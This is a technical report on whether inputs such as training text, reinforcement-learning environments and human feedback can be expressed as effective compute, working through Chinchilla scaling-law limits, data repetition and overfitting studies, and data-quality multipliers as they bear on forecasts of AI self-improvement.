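# Can Data, Training Environments and Human Feedback Be Counted as Effective Compute?

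## What effective compute measures, and what converting another input into it would mean

Effective compute measures the computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for how efficiently the training software uses it. Forecasters use it to put progress from more chips and progress from better methods on a single scale. It matters most in forecasts of AI self-improvement, in which AI systems take over improving AI software and so speed up progress. Many of these forecasts track little else. But a model also learns from text, practice tasks, human judgements and, for some skills, contact with the world outside the computer. A forecast can combine all these inputs into one number without losing information if they can be converted into amounts of compute. Otherwise, one of them could run short while compute is plentiful, and the forecast would miss the shortage.

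### Compute and the other things a model learns from

Compute here means arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The model is a large network with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually to improve the network's output.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, split into tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each, and the model learns to predict the next token.

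Post-training then prepares this base model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, each complete attempt (a rollout) is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come in training environments, which include the tools the model can use and a rule for scoring its attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups, give the example of a code repository at a point in its history where some tests fail. The model edits the code, and a verifier, in this case the test suite, checks whether the repair worked.

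Many goals have no test suite. For example, nobody can write a short program that decides whether an answer is tactful. For such goals, developers collect human feedback. People compare the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model then scores further attempts in place of the human judges.

The operations used in training are easy to count. Pretraining takes about C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations for generating the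 rollouts, running a reference model over them, and updating the parameters. Assuming the usual 2N operations per token for a forward pass, each rollout token takes about 10N operations, compared with 6N for a pretraining token.

The arithmetic from every stage of training can be added into a single total. That total doesn't count the text, tasks or judgments the arithmetic is applied to, though they affect what it achieves. Barber and Denain report that a developer who adds compute to reinforcement learning without diverse, high-quality environments risks wasting much of it.

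### A curve shifted to the left

For a fixed recipe, meaning one architecture, one training method and one approach to data, capability rises with training compute. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its curve of capability against compute lies further to the left. Anson Ho defines software progress by this shift in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The size of the shift, called the compute multiplier or compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier.

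Suppose the old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new recipe needs 2.5 × 10²³, which makes the multiplier 4. If a lab spends the full 10²⁴ FLOP on the new recipe, matching the resulting model with the old recipe would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the model's effective compute. If the lab also triples its training compute, effective compute rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the starting point. Comparisons across generations of models use the same measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the effective training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 100,000 to a million times that of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier.

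This assumes that the two curves are parallel. If they are, the new recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, so one number describes the saving. If the new curve is steeper, the saving grows with the budget, and a multiplier is accurate only at the budget where it was measured. Ho acknowledges that treating the curves as parallel is a simplification.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption that one multiplier holds at every scale, using the largest architectural change of the past decade. They trained small models over a range of compute budgets, some with the older LSTM design and others with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.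 They therefore replace the multiplier with a function f(C), where the new recipe needs C/f(C) operations to match the old recipe on C operations, and a single multiplier is the value of f at one compute budget.

The experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, and extrapolating from them is fragile, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain over LSTMs was 3,360 times at 2023 compute budgets. When they change the gap between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, holding the curve fixed at the low end of their measurements, the estimate ranges from 485 to almost 36,000 times.

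Older statistical work could not have shown whether gains depend on scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Assuming that gains do not depend on scale, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Versions of the formula in which the slopes differed or changed predicted unseen models about as well. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI warns against applying the result to small compute budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes a parallel shift in its main estimate and leaves the alternative to later work.

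When slopes differ, the choice of baseline also matters. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The multiplier for this series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The models are the same in both cases, so a figure for effective compute means little without a stated baseline.

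### The formula behind the curve

The curve of capability against compute hides a choice, because a developer can spend the same budget on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law that treats the two separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because the next word in natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the error due to the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^β is the error due to training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they fall. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β =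 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, made up of an irreducible 1.69, 0.08 from the model's limited size and 0.16 from the limited amount of text. An earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is higher, about 1.99, for a similar amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and text in roughly equal proportion, so a larger compute budget calls for more text as well as a larger model.

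The formula is better at dividing a budget than at predicting runs far from those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as that gap widens.

### Why forecasters want a single quantity

In models of AI self-amplification, better software raises the effective compute of the next model, which makes that model a better AI researcher, and better AI researchers improve the software further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write capability as a function of A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. The product A × T is convenient because scaling studies have already measured how capability responds to T. If A enters in exactly the same way, researchers can use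 those measurements to infer how capability responds to better software, which is much harder to observe. It is most useful for studying a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. T then hardly changes, so nearly all growth in effective compute comes from A.

Effective compute relies on an assumption about everything that is neither A nor T. Cunningham and colleagues say that A and T are interchangeable only if software gains are the same at every scale, and they list data as an input to capability "beyond effective compute" that could become a bottleneck. Other writers include data in A. Ho, for example, counts better training data as software, like a better architecture, and suspects that data accounts for most of the measured gains. A lab that filters its text more carefully therefore raises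 A in Ho's accounting and D in Cunningham and colleagues'. Neither choice is wrong, but a forecaster who uses a growth rate that includes data gains in a model that counts data separately implicitly assumes that the supply of better data will keep up.

Ho and colleagues split software progress into gains that make each parameter more effective and gains that make each token more effective, but the two are hard to separate statistically. Most of the progress seemed to come from tokens, which would ease concerns about running out of text. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this weak evidence because the margins of error are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result.

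### A compute equivalent is not a substitute

The claim that data "converts into" compute can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a gain from data has a compute equivalent, meaning that some amount of extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. The stronger claim is substitution, meaning that a developer who lacks the data can use more compute instead and still get the result. The weaker claim is about measurement and can nearly always be made. A forecast that uses compute to represent all other inputs requires the stronger claim.

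Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did much to establish the practice of quoting compute equivalents in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for improvements that developers make after pretraining. Their procedure is to measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, measure it again with the enhancement, estimate the compute C′ that would reach the higher performance without the enhancement, and divide C′ by C. They worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds.

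OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human demonstrations and then against a reward model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved instruction following as much as increasing the training compute more than 3,900 times, although the extra training took only about 0.3 percent of the original compute. They did not estimate the cost of human labour, even though the people who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers made the gain possible. The figure measures what the feedback was worth in compute, but it is little evidence about substitution because it does not show how a developer without annotators could obtain that feedback.

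We can quantify this with the scaling law. Suppose Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were all the text in existence, and a developer wanted the loss that the same model would have reached with more text. Under the formula, the developer could reach it only by training a larger model. Solving for that model's size gives the following compute budgets, as multiples of Chinchilla's training compute.

| Text the developer would have liked | Compute with that text | Compute with the original text and a larger model |
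|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 times as much | 4 | 18 |
| 8 times as much | 8 | about 340 |
| 16 times as much | 16 | no amount is enough |

The last row follows from the shape of the formula. As N grows without limit, A/N^α falls to zero but B/D^β stays fixed, so the loss can never drop below 1.85. The exact figures are less reliable, because the model in the third row would have about 24 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest model in the fit. The formula also leaves out some ways to spend compute on a fixed stock of text, such as training on it several times.

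Yet the gain in that last row has an unremarkable compute equivalent. By the same formula, a developer who is free to choose both model size and the amount of text reaches the same loss with about 15 times Chinchilla's compute. The option that needs the least compute is to train a model of some 110 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, over nine times the text that was supposed to be available. Davidson and colleagues' procedure calculates C′ under optimal training, which places no limit on text, so converting a data gain into compute this way assumes that the developer can get more data.

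### Three tests for an input

The literature has no agreed criteria for distinguishing an equivalent of compute from a substitute for it. The three tests used here are this report's own framing, and an input can pass one and fail another.

*Is the exchange rate finite?* An input can be converted into compute only if some amount of compute, however large, would achieve the same result without that input. In the table above, the rate climbs steeply until no finite rate exists. The formal definition given by Gundlach and colleagues allows for this. If one recipe levels off below the performance of another, the function f(C) has no value, because matching the better recipe would take "infinite" compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a related limit. Ho notes that it moves the curve to the left for capability levels that an existing model has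 already reached, but does not by itself make higher levels reachable.

*Is the rate the same at every scale and for every task?* The LSTM comparison shows that a rate can change greatly with scale, and it can vary even more across tasks. The human feedback worth 3,900 times the compute in following instructions was worth more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks and did not help on many more. Davidson and colleagues also examined a carefully cleaned collection of scientific text, which was worth about 5 times the compute on science and engineering questions and over 67 times in mathematics. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as 5 times the compute, because the benefits of compute tend to be more general. Failing this test is less serious than failing the first, because a modeller who knows how the rate varies can write it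 as a function, though this takes more than one measurement from one benchmark at one scale.

*Can developers make the input inside a data centre?* A developer may know exactly how much compute an input is worth and still have to wait for people, companies or physical processes to supply it. AI systems could write and grade automatically checked programming exercises on the chips they already use. A person's judgement, or a record of how a machine behaves on a factory floor, has to come from outside. While AI progress moves at human speed, outside suppliers can keep up, so this difference matters little. It would matter a great deal in a software intelligence explosion, because research inside the data centre would accelerate while supply from outside might not.

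An input that passes all three tests can be counted as effective compute without distorting the forecast. If an input has a steady, finite conversion rate but comes only from outside sources, it can be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute, but a forecast has to track its supply separately because compute can't produce more of it.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can also refer to a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage, a division that Tom Davidson's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) credits to Herbie Bradley. In a shortage of quantity, developers need more of the kind of data they already have, such as text like Wikipedia's. In a shortage of quality, they need better examples of skills the data already teaches. They may have plenty of solutions to hard mathematics problems, for example, but few in which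 an expert sets out every step. In a shortage of coverage, they have no examples of some skill or body of knowledge, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

The scaling law treats the quantity, quality and coverage of data differently. Quantity is the D in the formula, so a shortage directly raises the loss. Quality has no symbol, but better text changes the fitted constants, which is why it looks like a compute multiplier. Coverage does not appear, because D counts tokens regardless of subject and L averages the error over text like the training text. A model can therefore have a very low loss even if its training data included nothing about a particular factory's machines. The formula can't be used to work out whether more compute would make up for that gap, or at what rate. The evidence has to come from measuring how well models do tasks that their data left out.

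## How far extra compute can replace fresh text

Text is the easiest input to express as compute, because the scaling law contains both. The table in the previous section showed how much compute a lower loss would take with Chinchilla's text held fixed. A developer who is running out of text needs to know instead how much less text a larger model can use and still reach the same loss. This can be calculated from the same formula, and there is again a limit that no amount of compute can pass.

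### The limit in the formula

Start with a compute-optimal model, one whose developer has split the budget between parameters and tokens to get the lowest possible loss. Compute is about 6ND, so at a fixed budget, one percent more parameters means one percent fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the size term, A/N^α, by α percent of its value. The missing tokens raise the text term, B/D^β, by β percent of its value. At the optimum the two changes cancel:

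αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the text term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) times the text term. If the model grows without limit, its size term vanishes, and the text term can rise by that same factor before the loss gets any worse. Since the text term is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can cut the text by a factor of at most

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5.

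At Chinchilla's compute budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the published constants put the optimum at about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, a smaller model and more text than Hoffmann and colleagues used. At that optimum, the size term of the loss is 0.11 and the text term is 0.13. An infinitely large model would have a size term of zero, so its text term could rise to 0.24 at the same loss, which corresponds to about 350 billion tokens. The table gives the compute needed to cut the text part of the way to that minimum without changing the loss.

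| Text available | Model needed | Compute, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 trillion tokens | 33 billion parameters | 1 |
| Half | 79 billion | 1.2 |
| A quarter | about 400 billion | 3.1 |
| An eighth | about 400 trillion | about 1,500 |
| A tenth | no size is enough | no amount is enough |

Training on a tenth less text takes less than half a percent more compute, because near the optimum a slightly larger model on slightly less text does about as well. Compute replaces text easily in the first three rows, but the extra compute needed to replace each unit of text rises about 500-fold as the text shrinks from a quarter to an eighth of the original amount. Soon after that, no amount of compute can replace the missing text.

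The limit depends only on the exponents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to newer models and got α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, so the larger exponent is now for text rather than model size. The limit is again about 8.5, but this agreement is partly luck, because varying each exponent within its 95 percent confidence interval gives limits from about 6 to 13.

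The limit also depends on the starting model's size and how much text it was trained on. Many developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. The size term in such a model's loss is still large, and a larger model would reduce it. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the 2022 constants imply that an infinitely large model could match the loss with about 58 times less text. Most of that saving comes from reversing the earlier choice of a small model.

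The formula adds the size and text terms separately, which implies that a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They found that the penalty for having less text grew with model size. If that holds in general, a larger model makes up for less missing text than the table suggests.

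### Human learners and the hope for larger models

People learn language from far less text than models do, and some researchers hope that larger models will close the gap. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited the scaling-law limit to argue against this. The argument for larger models is that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while the largest current models have, by Patel's estimate, about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models are more sample-efficient, so models 10 to 100 times larger might learn from text as efficiently as people do.

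Patel replies that even infinitely many parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of only about ten (the 8.5 above, rounded up). By the same formula, a model 20 times larger, matching the synapse count, would cut it by a factor of about 4.5.

The gap between people and models is much wider than that. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and an 8.5-fold saving from infinite model size would still leave a ratio of nearly 6,000. Changing the constants would not close the gap either. With β held at 0.28, α would have to fall from 0.34 to about 0.05 for infinite size to reduce the data needed by even a factor of a thousand.

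One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn does not start from nothing. Patel answers that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which one or two percent codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution may have produced a good learning procedure, but the genome is too small to hold what a model stores. Pretraining by evolution would also not explain why an already trained model needs so many examples of each new skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting 16 years of physical experience as training data, Patel estimates that the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than self-driving cars have needed.

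Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting the senses raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. He discounts the objection because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But a deaf person still has sight and touch, so the example shows only that no single sense is essential, not how much all the senses contribute together.

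The two sides of the comparison also measure different things. The scaling law predicts average error over web text, most of which no individual person could predict well. A model's training text covers law, chemistry and hundreds of languages, and someone raised on 200 million tokens learns only a small part of that. The figure of 50,000 therefore overstates the difference in learning ability, though the driving example suggests that a large difference would remain after any correction. Patel's narrower conclusion, that adding parameters to current models will not produce human sample efficiency, follows from the formula and holds for every set of constants above. It doesn't rule out reaching that efficiency through a different way of learning from the same text.

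### Reading the same text again

The derivation assumes that the model sees each token once. A developer with spare compute can also train on the same text for several complete passes, called epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023), the standard account of what this gains, found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, after which each further epoch added less. In the paper's formula, the value of extra epochs decays exponentially, so a corpus can never be worth more than a fixed multiple of its size.

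Qin and colleagues kept this shape but let the multiple vary. They call the original text D and the derived tokens D′, whether those are repeats or paraphrases, and replace the D in the scaling law with

D + ηD′

The token effectiveness η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, from 1 for a perfect substitute down to 0 for no value. Writing r for D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra epochs, they fit

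η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*))

For small r this is close to 1. As r grows, the contribution of all derived tokens together levels off at R* times D, so the corpus is never worth more than D(1 + R*) fresh tokens. R* itself depends on the size of the model and the amount of fresh text:

R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ

The constants come from models of 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens. The training took over 250,000 hours on H100 chips. For repetition, the natural logarithm of K is 10.93, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. The table uses these values, and the corresponding ones for paraphrases, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter column extrapolates to a model more than ten times larger than any in the fit.

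| | 600 million parameters | 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh text | 12 billion tokens | 140 billion tokens |
| R* for repetition | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Value of the corpus after 4 epochs | 3.1 times its size | 2.3 times |
| Value after unlimited epochs | 5.0 times | 2.5 times |
| R* for paraphrases | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Value with unlimited paraphrases | 1.7 times | 1.03 times |

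At 600 million parameters, each repeated token in a four-epoch run is worth about 0.7 of a fresh token on average. By sixteen epochs, the average has dropped to 0.26, and the total value of the corpus is within 2 percent of its ceiling. The larger model has a lower ceiling and reaches it sooner.

Paraphrases did better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse above about 190 million. The near-zero value at 7 billion parameters applies to one way of paraphrasing. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times in a few set styles, and they did not count the compute used for rewriting. Stronger models that rewrite text in other ways can do better, as a later section describes.

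The two exponents for repetition almost cancel when multiplied out, so R* is roughly proportional to D^(−0.42) and hardly depends on N. Under this fit, the most that repetition can add, as a fraction of the corpus, falls by a factor of about 2.6 when the corpus is ten times larger. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the formula puts that limit at about a quarter. But this corpus is over 300 times the size of the largest in the experiments, and the confidence interval for ρ runs from −0.71 to −0.15, so the figure at most suggests that repetition adds proportionally less as the corpus grows.

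*Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports that gains from repeated data also saturate in jet tagging, a particle-physics task in which a model identifies what produced a spray of particles. Models trained on repeated data needed about ten times the compute to match the loss of models trained compute-optimally without repetition.

### When repetition does harm

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, which is called overfitting, and its error on new text rises. The formulas of Muennighoff and of Qin and colleagues don't capture this, because they allow a repeated token to be worthless but never harmful. Extra compute on a fixed corpus can go to a bigger model or more passes, but each limits the benefit of the other, because larger models have more room to memorise.

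Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the harm a term of its own. With U for the number of unique tokens and R for the number of extra epochs, the simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

In the third term, repeated tokens count as much as fresh ones. The fourth term is a penalty for overfitting that grows with each pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. Beyond some compute budget, the penalty from another pass exceeds its benefit, and compute is better used to train a larger model for fewer epochs.

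Lovelace and colleagues compared three formulas by training the model that each one predicts is best for a given budget. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the original Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, gives a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs. The 2023 formula gives 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and their own gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The three models reached perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 respectively, where lower perplexity means less prediction error.

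Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice in 2023, to use smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the single-epoch constants used in the 2023 analysis. Those constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and explained only 71 percent of the variance in the 2023 single-epoch results. Constants fitted to the 2023 runs explain 99 percent, and with them the two analyses agree.

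In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured almost the same penalty directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each run with models of the same size trained on fresh text. The extra loss from repetition followed R × N/U raised to the power 1.07, so it was nearly proportional to Lovelace and colleagues' fourth term. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared ended worse than a single pass over the same text, a result that no effective-token formula can reproduce. Across all runs, a formula with a separate penalty had a typical error of 3 percent in the loss, compared with 13 percent for the effective-token formula.

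Their measurements also clear up an apparent contradiction over model size by showing that larger models tolerate less repetition only if they get no more text than smaller ones. Across eight models trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number on web text stayed near 4 at every size.

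The advice on how to spend additional compute still differs somewhat. In Chai and Xiong's fit for a fixed corpus, model size and epochs grow together until the loss stops improving, which for 500 million tokens happens at 164 million parameters and about 5 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues' much larger models lie beyond that range, where Chai and Xiong accept that compute should go to model size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) also gives overfitting its own term but lets the developer buy more data. As data becomes more expensive, its formula favours a smaller corpus and more epochs. This is compatible with the advice to limit epochs, because Lovelace and colleagues assume that the developer cannot get more text.

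A more serious disagreement concerns how the number of training tokens per parameter affects the value of repeated text. In Qin and colleagues' fit, repeated tokens lose value as this ratio rises. Chai and Xiong measured the reverse: repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten epochs at 300. They suspect the discrepancy comes from inferring a token's value from a fitted curve, which magnifies small errors wherever the curve is nearly flat. When they tried this method on their own runs, the trend disappeared. But the training recipes also differ, as Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting, while Chai and Xiong used none.

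The dispute has large consequences for the long runs that developers favour today. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 960 billion tokens of fresh text, extrapolating Qin and colleagues' fit implies that repeating the text could at most match having 1.65 times as much fresh text. Extrapolating Chai and Xiong's fit to the same scale implies that 17 epochs would match having about 9 times as much. Neither team trained at anything close to that scale. The direct measurements are the better evidence on the direction of the trend, but how much repetition adds at the frontier is not known even to within a factor of five.

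The rate varies with the kind of text too. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources. After 16 epochs, its error on code had risen well above its lowest point, but its error on books had not risen. Showing each piece of text many times in a row was far more harmful than showing it once per epoch.

### Better methods on the same text

All of these results take the training method more or less as given. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a better method could get out of a fixed corpus if compute were unlimited. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tuned the model size and number of epochs for a standard recipe, which reached a best loss of about 3.75. Adding more epochs or parameters eventually made the loss worse, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The derivation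 at the start of this section lets the model grow without limit, but with the standard recipe and so little text, growth soon stops helping.

Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so the model keeps only patterns that the text repeatedly reinforces. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

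They then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. An unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34, better than a single model of unlimited size. If the models in the ensemble were also unlimited in size, the estimate would fall to 3.17.

Kim and colleagues converted these losses into amounts of text by calculating how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match them. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the standard recipe's loss curve as 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, with D in billions of tokens. Setting the loss to 3.17 gives D ≈ 1.07, or about 5.3 times the 200 million tokens available. Kim and colleagues' figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 5.17 times. Heavy weight decay alone accounts for a factor of 2.29.

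These are extrapolations to infinite compute, but much of the gain appeared in models that the team trained. The best single model performed as if it had been trained on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models as if on 3.75 times as much. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use, because every member has to process every input. Kim and colleagues therefore distilled an ensemble of eight into a single 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83 percent of the improvement.

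The company Q Labs runs a similar public challenge, NanoGPT Slowrun, which fixes the training text at 100 million tokens. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the challenge's largest saving in text as of June 2026, reaching a loss that the reference recipe would need 12.9 times as much text to match. In this method, a training run repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and saves a copy of the model at the end of every cycle. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. A final step uses held-out text to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction.

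In the Slowrun results, the compute needed to replace each additional token of fresh text rises steeply. A conventional ensemble of eight models, trained for 256 epochs in total, matched training on about 10 times as much text. The new method raised this to about 12 times at the same number of epochs, and to 12.9 times at 960. The longer run processed 96 billion tokens to match 1.29 billion fresh ones, or about 74 for each fresh token. Going from 256 to 960 epochs took roughly 800 more processed tokens for each additional fresh token matched.

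Researchers keep finding smaller improvements. Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict the next word from copies of the text with random gaps, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times the text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design that reuses the model's computation from the previous position in the text. For a model of fixed size, the design helped as much as having 1.38 times the text and used about 25 percent more training compute. A developer who is free to add parameters and fresh text does about as well by using that extra compute on a larger standard model. The design is therefore valuable to a developer who is short of text and almost worthless to one who isn't, so a single compute multiplier can't describe its value to both.

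### A ceiling that rises

Better training methods can get more out of a given corpus, but so far none has removed the limit on how much. Every recipe that Kim and colleagues studied levels off at a finite loss for a given amount of text, even with infinite compute. They also trained on up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against text for each recipe. The curves had almost the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, and flattened out at similar losses, from 1.89 to 1.96. As with the compute multiplier, parallel curves would mean that the better recipe saves the same proportion of text at every scale. However, the curves were fitted to four corpus sizes, and if the small differences between the final losses are real, the proportion saved will change with corpus size.

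Stretching the supply of text by a constant factor delays a shortage by a fixed time. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and the supply of web text by only 3 percent. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues and scale text and model size equally, a fourfold increase in compute requires twice the text. At those rates, a method that makes text go 5.17 times as far covers about two and a half years of growth, and one that makes it go 12.9 times as far covers nearly four. Both estimates depend on gains measured on 100 or 200 million tokens carrying over to corpora at least 50,000 times larger. Lovelace and colleagues warn that their results, from models of up to a billion parameters, may not hold for frontier models.

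Researchers need new methods to postpone the shortage further, because more compute for the old ones won't do it. In terms of the first test, compute has a finite exchange rate with text only up to a limit, and that limit depends on the software. A forecast can therefore track the stock of fresh text separately and multiply it by a factor for how far current methods stretch it. Raising that factor counts as software progress, which AI researchers could make inside a data centre. Human learners suggest that the factor could go much higher than 13, though nobody has yet found a method that achieves this.

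## Data quality expressed as a compute multiplier

Developers can also get more out of a stock of text by training only on the best of it. Better text, like a better architecture, acts as a compute multiplier, and most estimates of software progress combine the two gains. But good text, unlike a good architecture, runs out as developers scale up training. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the measured progress came from better text, and whether a multiplier measured on small models still holds for large ones.

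### How developers raise the quality of text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, duplication and broken formatting. Developers first filter it with simple rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several standard filters to a random sample of the archive. A filter for English kept 28 percent of the text, and a rule against repetitive pages kept 45 percent. RefinedWeb, a recipe that combines these with similar rules, kept 13 percent. DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and selects the best of what remains, kept 2 percent.

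That last selection relies on a classifier, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) analyses the procedure. A developer gathers a small set of documents known to be good, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, scores every page and keeps the top fraction. A perfect classifier would rank each page by how likely it is to appear in the good set divided by how likely it is to appear on the ordinary web, so it would favour both pages that resemble the good examples and pages that are unlike most of the web.

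Developers also choose a mixture, meaning the share of training text that comes from each source or topic. Some set the shares by hand, while others tune them in separate experiments or adjust them during training. A more direct method is to choose text that resembles the tests the model will face. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to example questions from ten benchmarks and, in their main experiments, kept the top tenth of the text.

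### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Training loss is a poor way to compare two data collections, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality. Researchers instead train models on each collection at several compute budgets, score them on a fixed set of tests, and plot score against compute. As with two architectures, the multiplier is the ratio of the budgets at which the two curves reach the same score.

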